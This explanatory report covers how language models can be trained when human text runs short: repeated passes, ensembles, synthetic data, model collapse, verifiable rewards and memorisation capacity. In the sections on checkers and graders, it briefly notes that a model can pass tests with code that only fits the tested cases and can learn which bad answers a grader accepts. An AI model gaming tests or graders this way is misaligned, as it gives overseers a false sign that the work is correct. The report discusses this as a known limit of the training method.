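Developers who can't get more text can train a model on the same text again. Until about 2023, they trained most large language models on each text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating it. Experiments since then have found that a few extra passes are almost as good as new text. With far more compute, a model can learn about as much from a small dataset as from one ten times its size, but researchers got that result with datasets hundreds of thousands of times smaller than those used to train leading models.

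### The first few passes

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for hundreds of passes over the same text. They compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on 178 billion tokens in total. The model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the model trained entirely on new text. Smaller models trained on up to four passes also scored about as well on 19 language tasks as those trained on new text.

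To predict the effect of more passes, the team assumed that each reading of a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the readings gives, to a close approximation,

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(p-1)/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $p$ is the number of passes and $D'$ is the effective size of the dataset, meaning the amount of new text that would teach the model as much in one pass. The constant $R^*$, fitted to 182 training runs, is about 15.4. For 100 trillion distinct tokens and four passes,

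$$D' = 100\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right)\right] \approx 373 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

| Passes | Tokens read, in trillions | Effective size, in trillions | Effective size as a share of tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 400 | 373 | 93% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 | 66% |
| 64 | 6,400 | 1,613 | 25% |

The effective size never exceeds about 1,640 trillion tokens, however many passes the model makes. Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock includes a factor of at most five for repetition, which this formula reaches in fewer than six passes.

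### When repetition does harm

In Muennighoff's formula, another pass over the same text always helps at least slightly. In practice, too many passes cause overfitting, where the model learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The team saw this in some runs but removed them as outliers before fitting the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modelled the harm directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their formula treats repeated tokens as if they were new and then adds a penalty. In its simplest version,

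$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(pU)^{\beta}} + P\,(p-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each extra pass, and it grows faster for a model that is large relative to its text. In the version that fits best, each extra pass also does more harm than the last.

The two formulas differ on how best to use spare compute. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best model under Muennighoff's formula has 950 million parameters and trains for seven passes, while the best under Lovelace's has 2.2 billion parameters and trains for three. Lovelace's team trained both, and the larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

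Large datasets may tolerate more repetition than these experiments suggest. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) tested language models on 0.2 to 2 billion distinct tokens for 100 passes, and the number of useful passes rose with the size of the dataset. Lovelace's penalty also shrinks as $U$ grows, but only if the model doesn't grow with it. If the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens stays the same, the simple version of the penalty depends only on the number of passes.

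Post-training can benefit from much more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 worked examples of long reasoning could give better results than a single pass over a larger set.

### Repeats inside a dataset

Four passes over a dataset repeat every document equally, so each document keeps the same share of the training. Duplicates within a dataset give some documents a larger share, because the model trains on them many times and on the rest only once.

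Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much such duplicates harm models with 34 to 344 million parameters. In every run with repeats, 90 per cent of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10 per cent from a smaller pool of repeated documents. The team kept the total number of tokens fixed and varied the size of the pool. For the largest model, the repeated documents supplied about 690 million tokens, either from a large pool repeated a few times or from a tiny one repeated thousands of times.

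The worst case was in between, at about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times. A model trained without repeats could have reached the same loss with 67 per cent of the compute. If the repeated text had only been useless, it would have wasted about a tenth of the compute, so it must also have interfered with what the model learned from the rest of the text. The team's explanation, based on a simpler statistical model, is that a medium-sized pool of repeated text has a strong influence and is too big to memorise harmlessly, whereas a learner can memorise a tiny pool without much effect on the rest, and a large pool repeated a few times carries little extra weight.

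The worst repeats raised the loss by only 1 to 4 per cent, so "destroys" is too strong a word for this result. The result is also hard to apply to large models. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest, and extending that trend to 70 billion parameters gives an impossible number below one. The experiment is still a good reason to remove documents that appear hundreds of times, and it doesn't contradict the finding that four passes over a whole dataset do little harm.

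### Training with plenty of compute and little text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They worked mainly with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, extra passes and extra parameters both led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Three changes helped:

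- *Stronger regularisation.* Regularisation is any method that discourages a model from fitting accidental details. Kim's team used weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one, and with it, larger models kept improving.
- *Ensembles.* The team trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.
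- *Distillation.* Running eight models for every answer is expensive, so the team had an ensemble of eight generate text and trained one small model on that text together with the original. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

A single model with strong weight decay matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched 3.75 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The gains were similar at four dataset sizes up to 1.6 billion tokens, but DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 32 trillion tokens, 20,000 times the largest of these.

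Kim's team also tried the methods on an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on more than seventeen times as much text, 73 billion tokens, averaged 39.2. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings. Reducing the batch size alone raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

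The research group Q Labs has pushed the idea furthest with Slowrun, a challenge to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised that ratio to 12.9 by saving many versions of a model during training and having each learn from the predictions of the one before. This took 960 passes through the text in total.

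Part of the harm from repetition seems to come from poor training settings. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times the usual strength cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) adjusted weight decay to the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the number of passes. On 100 million tokens, the loss with Lovelace's method was lowest at about $10^{19}$ FLOP and rose with more compute. With adjusted settings and ensembles, the loss kept falling up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, where perplexity was 14 per cent below the best result from Lovelace's method.

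### Filling in gaps instead of continuing text

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a text involves the same prediction tasks. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Hiding different tokens on each pass creates new tasks from the same text.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when both make many passes over a small amount of text. In the largest test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary model trained in the same way. The training budget was about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 150 passes over 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code. Another diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens of text, scored just over 33 per cent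 on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. Diffusion models took longer to get ahead when there was more text or better text, so the method is less attractive for a developer with trillions of tokens, although larger models got ahead sooner.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also found an advantage for diffusion under heavy repetition. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to randomly hiding tokens, which can also be done with ordinary models. With token hiding and weight decay, ordinary models matched or beat diffusion models. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise helped ordinary models but didn't close the gap. Kim's results favour those who doubt diffusion's advantage, because they show how badly ordinary models do on repeated text when weight decay is left at its usual setting.

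### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from a dataset by dropping its worst pages, although this leaves less text. Suppose a developer keeps the best quarter of a dataset and trains on it four times. By Muennighoff's formula, this is worth 93 per cent as much as training on the same number of new tokens of equal quality. Filtering therefore helps if a model learns at least 7 per cent more per token from the selected text than from the full dataset. If the developer keeps only a sixteenth and trains on it 16 times, the selected text has to be about 50 per cent better.

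Muennighoff and colleagues tested two filters on models with 4.2 billion parameters. The first kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and training on that quarter almost twice improved results on language tasks. The second removed every document that shared a 100-character passage with another. It did not help, perhaps because so little text remained that the model had to be trained on it four times. They recommended using filters mainly on noisy datasets. They also found that replacing up to half the text with computer code did not worsen results on language tasks, which doubles the supply of training data for a developer who hasn't yet used code.

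The open model Olmo 3 combines several kinds of selection. Lovelace and colleagues cite it as an example of repeating the best text more often than the rest and of mid-training, a later stage of pre-training that uses smaller collections from particular fields. Its developers then made two passes over more than 2 million post-training examples. Repeating only the best text creates duplicates in the dataset, but Chudnovsky's results suggest that a few repeats of a large pool do little harm.

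Olmo scored 78.1 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while the far larger models in Stanford HAI's comparison scored between 91 and 96. The models also differ in their post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of better training methods. The researchers took one public dataset and one published training method from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of easy tests by a factor of 12, while better training methods cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Most of the newer datasets were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl, so better extraction and filtering probably account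 for much of the gain. The researchers warn that selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

### Is data efficiency rising fast enough?

Epoch AI forecasts that datasets will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 each year. Once the stock of text is fixed, developers would have to get 2.2 to 2.4 times as much out of it each year to match the benefit of that growth.

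| | Equivalent growth in text per year |
|---|---|
| Needed to replace growing datasets | 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold |
| Better datasets, 2019 to 2025 | 1.2-fold |
| All algorithmic progress, if it saves threefold in compute | 1.7-fold |
| More compute on the same text, from the Slowrun results | 1.4-fold |

The second and third rows convert savings in compute into savings in text. Dwarkesh Podcast reports that better datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.51 a year. Compute-optimal datasets grow as the square root of compute, so the text needed falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1.51}$, or about 1.2, a year. Overall algorithmic progress is commonly estimated at threefold a year, which converts to a 1.7-fold saving in text.

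The last row is a rough calculation. The Slowrun ensemble that Mandal and colleagues used as a baseline needed a tenth as much text because it trained models with 1.8 billion parameters for 256 passes in total. This used about 90,000 times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass over the same 100 million tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes seven years to increase that much, and a tenfold saving over seven years averages 1.4-fold a year. The gains would be uneven, because the first few passes take little compute and later improvements take far more.

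Multiplying the last two rows gives a factor of 2.4, just enough to replace the growth in datasets. But if the stock of text were fixed, models would still improve more slowly than before, because until now they have benefited from both algorithmic progress and growing datasets.

Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data. He thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* expects much faster progress, because AI systems that are very good at AI research could invent a learning method that needs far fewer examples. Slowrun gives some evidence that research can produce rapid gains. Its reported saving rose from tenfold in March 2026 to 12.9-fold in June, a pace of nearly threefold a year. But researchers had only recently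 started on the problem, and no developer could afford to use 90,000 times the compute-optimal amount on a dataset of trillions of tokens.

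## Can data made by models replace human text?

Developers can also train a model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. In pre-training, synthetic data has worked as an addition to human text, but nobody has shown that it can replace human text. It has been more useful in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a model's answers and developers can reward the correct ones. Models trained only on the unfiltered output of earlier models get worse with each generation.

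### How unchecked output leads to collapse

Model collapse begins with the loss of rare words and facts. Each model generates a finite amount of text, and some of these words and facts never appear in it. If the next model trains only on that text, it cannot learn them.

A simple example uses numbers instead of text. Suppose a model learns only the mean and the variance of its training data. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out the data are.) The model trains on $n$ numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, then generates $n$ new numbers, which are the next model's only training data. A sample's own mean is always at least as close a fit to that sample as the true mean, so each model slightly underestimates the variance. On average, the variance after $k$ rounds is

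$$V_k = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k.$$

| Numbers per round | Variance after 10 rounds | Variance after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The standard statistical correction for this bias doesn't prevent the collapse. With it, the average variance over many runs stays at 1, but the variance in almost every run still shrinks towards zero. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds before collapse is roughly proportional to $n$.

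They also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. A word that occurs $\lambda$ times in the original text survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. A word that occurs once has a 63 per cent chance of surviving one round, while a word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive a hundred. In a dataset of trillions of tokens, sampling error alone would therefore take a very long time to damage common language, though it could quickly remove a fact that only one page mentions.

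Language models can also make errors because they are too simple to represent their data or because training does not find the best parameters, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They tested the combined effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained further on Wikipedia articles. For every 64 tokens of the articles, the model wrote the next 64, and its successor trained on these continuations instead of the articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

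The later models still predicted real articles much better than OPT-125m had before it trained on any. When the team kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual phrasing each time.

### Collapse when developers keep the human text

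Developers have no reason to delete their human text when they generate new data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of children's stories, and each model then wrote an equally large set of new stories. When each new set replaced the last, the loss rose from round to round. When they added each new set to the originals and all the earlier sets, the loss stayed level or fell. The extra data was not the only reason, because models trained on a growing dataset of only synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

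They explained the result with a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, every model adds a new error to the ones it inherits, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the newest set makes up only $1/i$ of the training data in round $i$, and its contribution to the squared error is about $1/i^2$. The total can then never exceed

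$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the first model's error. For a dataset that grows but contains only synthetic data, the terms are $1/i$ instead, and their sum has no upper limit.

| Squared error relative to the first model | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each round replaces the data | 10 | 100 |
| Growing dataset, all synthetic | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data kept, synthetic data added | 1.55 | 1.63 |

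GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the experiment's original stories, which is an odd weakness in a study of human data. Image models in the same paper slowly got worse even when the data accumulated, and stopped generating details such as glasses. An error with an upper limit can still do harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on accumulated synthetic data ended up worse than a model trained only on real data.

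Researchers disagree about whether collapse is inevitable, partly because they define it differently. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes several of them, including error that grows without limit, variety that shrinks to nothing, and a change in the scaling law that relates performance to the amount of data. Gerstgrasser's theoretical result rules out unlimited error when developers keep the original data, but it doesn't rule out a permanent loss of quality.

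Several remedies for model collapse work in theory. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists keeping old data and adding new human data in every round. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model receives only stable data. Developers have large archives of web pages from before ChatGPT, so their models would collapse completely only if they stopped using these archives. Developers are more likely to have trouble with recent facts, because models write much of the new text on the web.

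### Rewriting human text

A model can also rewrite human documents, drawing its facts from them. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to see how much this helps. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote some of these pages in the style of an encyclopaedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the pages. The team measured each trained model's loss on 14 collections of English text and on Wikipedia articles.

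| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No clear improvement |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web pages | Worse |

In a finer search, the best share of encyclopaedia-style text was about 30 per cent at every scale tested. The best share of questions and answers fell from about half in small experiments to about 30 per cent in larger ones. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent in small experiments and rose with scale.

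Pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model made better training data than those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and did worse on the encyclopaedia style. This makes sense if most of the useful information comes from the original page. Using a small model also keeps the added compute low. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations to read each token of the original and about as many to write each token of the new version. Training DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, takes about 222 billion operations per token. Rewriting a third of its training text would add only about 4 per cent to that compute.

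If a fivefold to tenfold saving in text held for the largest models, it would delay Epoch AI's forecast date for running out of text by about 1.8 to 2.6 years. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the forecast already accounts for developers filtering web pages. Rewriting a page with a model also removes menus, advertising and bad grammar, and Kang's team compared rewritten pages with unfiltered ones, so applying their full saving to the forecast would count some of the gain twice.

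The models in the experiment were also all smaller than the one that wrote their synthetic text, so they may have gained partly by learning from a more capable model. The developer of the world's best model has no more capable model to use. Kang and colleagues found signs that synthetic text is less useful for larger models.

Kang and colleagues' results weaken the most pessimistic claims about collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it, and an earlier experiment had reported collapse with 1 per cent synthetic text in a 124-million-parameter model. In Kang's experiments, training data that was one-third rewritten text helped. Synthetic textbooks often raised the loss, which is more consistent with the warnings. But Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so they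 could not tell whether errors build up over several generations of models.

### Synthetic mathematics and the AI Index's verdict

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthLLM, a method for generating mathematics problems. Rather than rewriting single pages, the team selected mathematical pages from the web, extracted their concepts and combined concepts from different pages into new questions. Openly available models wrote both the questions and the answers. The team then trained existing Llama models further on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material.

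With all 4.5 billion tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 per cent on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.3. To predict the effect of more data, the team fitted

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the error rate, $D$ is the number of synthetic tokens, and $D_l$ stands for what the model had already learned in pre-training. $B$, $\beta$ and $E$ are fitted constants.

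| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 billion (predicted) | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that gains start to diminish at around 300 billion tokens, but that is 67 times as much data as they tested. Their curves also imply that the smaller model will overtake the larger one before a trillion tokens, which is unlikely and suggests that the curves are unreliable so far beyond the data. The experiment is good evidence that a few billion synthetic tokens can improve a pre-trained model's mathematics. It can't show whether synthetic text could replace human text in pre-training, because Meta had already pre-trained the Llama models on trillions of tokens.

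Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index overlooks this when it describes the SynthLLM models as "trained entirely on synthetic data". The Index concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training. Correcting the error about SynthLLM strengthens that conclusion, because the Index had presented those models as an example of succeeding without human text.

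The Index's claim that mixtures of real and synthetic data speed up training without leading to a better final model is less well supported. In Kang's fitted curves, every mixture has a lower irreducible loss than web pages alone, and the mixture with one third encyclopaedia-style text has the lowest. If these estimates are right, a mixture would still produce a better model with unlimited compute and data. But estimates of irreducible loss are very uncertain, as the two fits to the Chinchilla data showed, so it is still unclear whether rewritten text can lead to a better final model.

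Developers already train models on model-written text, although it isn't settled whether such text can replace human text. Alibaba presumably used it for Qwen3 because its own tests showed a benefit, but outsiders have no version of Qwen3 trained only on human text for comparison, so they can't tell how large the benefit was.

### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets new information from a checker instead of a document. The developer provides a problem and a way to check the answer, such as the correct number or a set of tests for a computer program. The model writes several attempts, and attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In a common version of the method, the training program compares each reward with the average for the group, $\bar r$:

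$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

It then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Nobody has to write an example solution, and more compute allows more attempts.

The problems must be the right difficulty. If every attempt at a problem passes or every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from it. When a share $p$ of attempts passes, the average of $A_i^2$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. Developers therefore need harder problems as the model improves, and they can also run short of those.

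The method uses a lot of compute for each thing the model learns. A check with two possible results provides at most one bit, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token gets about 2.9 bits from each new token of human text ($2/\ln 2$), or 29,000 bits from 10,000 tokens. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of those bits concern details such as which synonym the writer chose, while the checker's one bit shows whether the answer was right. Still, the small amount of information per attempt helps explain why xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

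In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, without any worked solutions, raised its pre-trained V3 model's score on a school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Developers can also save the successful attempts and use them to train other models. Stanford HAI is much more positive about synthetic data in post-training than in pre-training, and cites improvements in reasoning and handling long texts.

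Mathematics and programming suit the method because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Similarly, developers can run a program's tests in seconds. They can also create unlimited factoring problems by starting from the answer.

Even these checks can miss errors. A program can pass its tests with code that works only for the tested cases, and a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Software that checks formal proofs verifies every step, but someone first has to translate the problem correctly into the software's language.

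### Fields without a checker

No program can decide whether a legal argument is persuasive or a short story is good. Developers usually use a second model instead, which predicts which answer people would prefer. They also have experts write a list of criteria, such as the warnings a medical answer must include, and use a model to grade each attempt against the list.

These graders make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when good answers are rare. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is good, and the grader accepts 90 per cent of good attempts and 5 per cent of bad ones. Only about 15 per cent of the attempts it accepts will be good:

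$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

Training then rewards more bad answers than good ones. The problem can get worse as the model learns which kinds of bad answer the grader accepts. In November 2026, METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that unreliable grading is a real obstacle in the fields that most need a grader.

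Developers can also check a model's output against existing text or the outside world. They can hide the end of a passage, let the model reason about what comes next and reward it for matching what the human author wrote. Every document then supplies an answer to check against, but the model is rewarded for agreeing with the author, who may be wrong. Developers can also reward forecasts that come true or chemical recipes that work in a laboratory. These checks are reliable but slow, and the laboratory ones are expensive.

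### What AlphaZero could do that a language model can't

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known example of learning without human data. It began with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and played against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chances of winning, and a search used its output to look several moves ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had found and to predict who would win, which made the next search stronger.

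AlphaZero learned chess in about nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself on thousands of specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model similarly generates its own attempts, and a fixed rule scores them.

But AlphaZero had advantages in chess that language models lack. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so winning never became too easy or impossible, while a set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. Even random moves sometimes win a game of chess, but a language model with random parameters and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{51}$ attempts. So language models need pre-training on human text to get their first correct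 answers.

AlphaZero could discover new facts about chess by playing against itself, because the rules contain everything that determines who wins and any position it reached under them was a real chess position. A language model can't discover how patients respond to a new drug by writing to itself about medicine, because somebody has to observe the patients.

### Images, video and conversations

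Pictures and video could provide information that people haven't written down. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to about 1,350 trillion, compared with 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. They give no margin of error for images or video. If image and video tokens were as useful for training as text tokens, adding them would make the stock about four times as large and delay running out by a little over a year and a half. Much of the data in a video describes textures and movement, so it is probably far less useful than text for teaching a model to write or reason. Speech may be the most useful part of video because software can transcribe it.

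Shumailov and colleagues expect records of people's real interactions with AI systems to become more valuable as machine-written text spreads. If a chatbot received 2 billion messages a day, with 50 tokens in each, it would collect about 37 trillion tokens of human writing a year, roughly as much as the whole Qwen3 dataset. Many of the messages would contain the same questions, and others would be private. But the records can also show whether an answer was good, for example when a programmer keeps the suggested code or comes back with an error message. This gives the company that runs the chatbot a way to check answers in fields where no program can.

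## How much knowledge can a model hold, and is it limited to what people have written?

A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, and in experiments each parameter has held between about one and four bits. That is far too little to store the web word for word, and models are least reliable on facts that appear on few pages. Mathematical proofs from 2026 are strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that a model trained on human text can never know more than people have written. But they don't show that a model can learn what people know only from practice or observation.

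### Two bits or 3.6 bits per parameter

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a real web page contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and a program turned these into short biographies with varied wording. Every value came from a list of known length, so the information per person follows directly:

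$$\log_2(12 \times 28 \times 200) + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 + 1 \approx 48 \text{ bits}$$

The first five terms represent the attributes in the order above, and the last bit is for the pronoun. The name adds a few more bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on up to 20 million of these biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can learn the details of about 4 million people. In sparse models, nearly all the parameters still stored facts. An ordinary model had only 1.3 times the capacity of a sparse model with the same total size that used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time.

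Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no meaning at all. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. There is no pattern to learn, and a model can beat chance only by memorising. The number of bits it has memorised is

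$$M = 704\,n - H$$

where $n$ is the number of sequences and $H$ is the number of bits needed to encode them using the trained model's predictions. As the team added sequences, $M$ rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

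The two figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts about people, which their models had to learn from many differently worded sentences and could later use to answer questions. Their models also needed some capacity for the English around the facts. Morris and colleagues counted every bit that helped to reproduce the exact data, including bits from sequences the models had only partly memorised, so their figure is closer to a raw storage limit. Neither figure applies to every setup, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter when its small models memorised random labels. In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

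### A trillion parameters and the web

A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each, can hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. The indexed web has 510 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 trillion characters. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, so even perfectly compressed, the web would fill about 250,000 gigabytes. The model could hold about a thousandth of that, or a five-hundredth at Morris's 3.6 bits per parameter.

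Smaller models have even less room per training token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could memorise about 29 billion bits at Morris's rate, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Most of what it learned must therefore be patterns that many documents share. Morris and colleagues saw this when they trained models on real web text. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones, apparently because it had run out of room to memorise.

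The figure of a thousandth overstates the shortage of room, because much of the information in text concerns wording and repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words in total, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. But this is a guess about real text, and an estimate cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters trained for 100 passes. Whether a trillion parameters are enough depends on how many obscure facts the model is supposed to know.

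### Why models miss rare facts

A model reaches its full capacity only if it is exposed to each fact many times during training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and stored only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through the web may expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. A fact that appears on one page gets only four exposures in four passes, and would need to be on 25 pages to get 100.

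Junk in the training text further reduces how many useful facts a model can store. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures, but only threefold at 300. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text took much less computation than adding exposures and shrank the drop from 20-fold to twofold, apparently because the models learned to prioritize text with the marker.

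Kandpal and colleagues had already found the same pattern in real text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the team found evidence that the documents caused the difference. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about those facts competitively.

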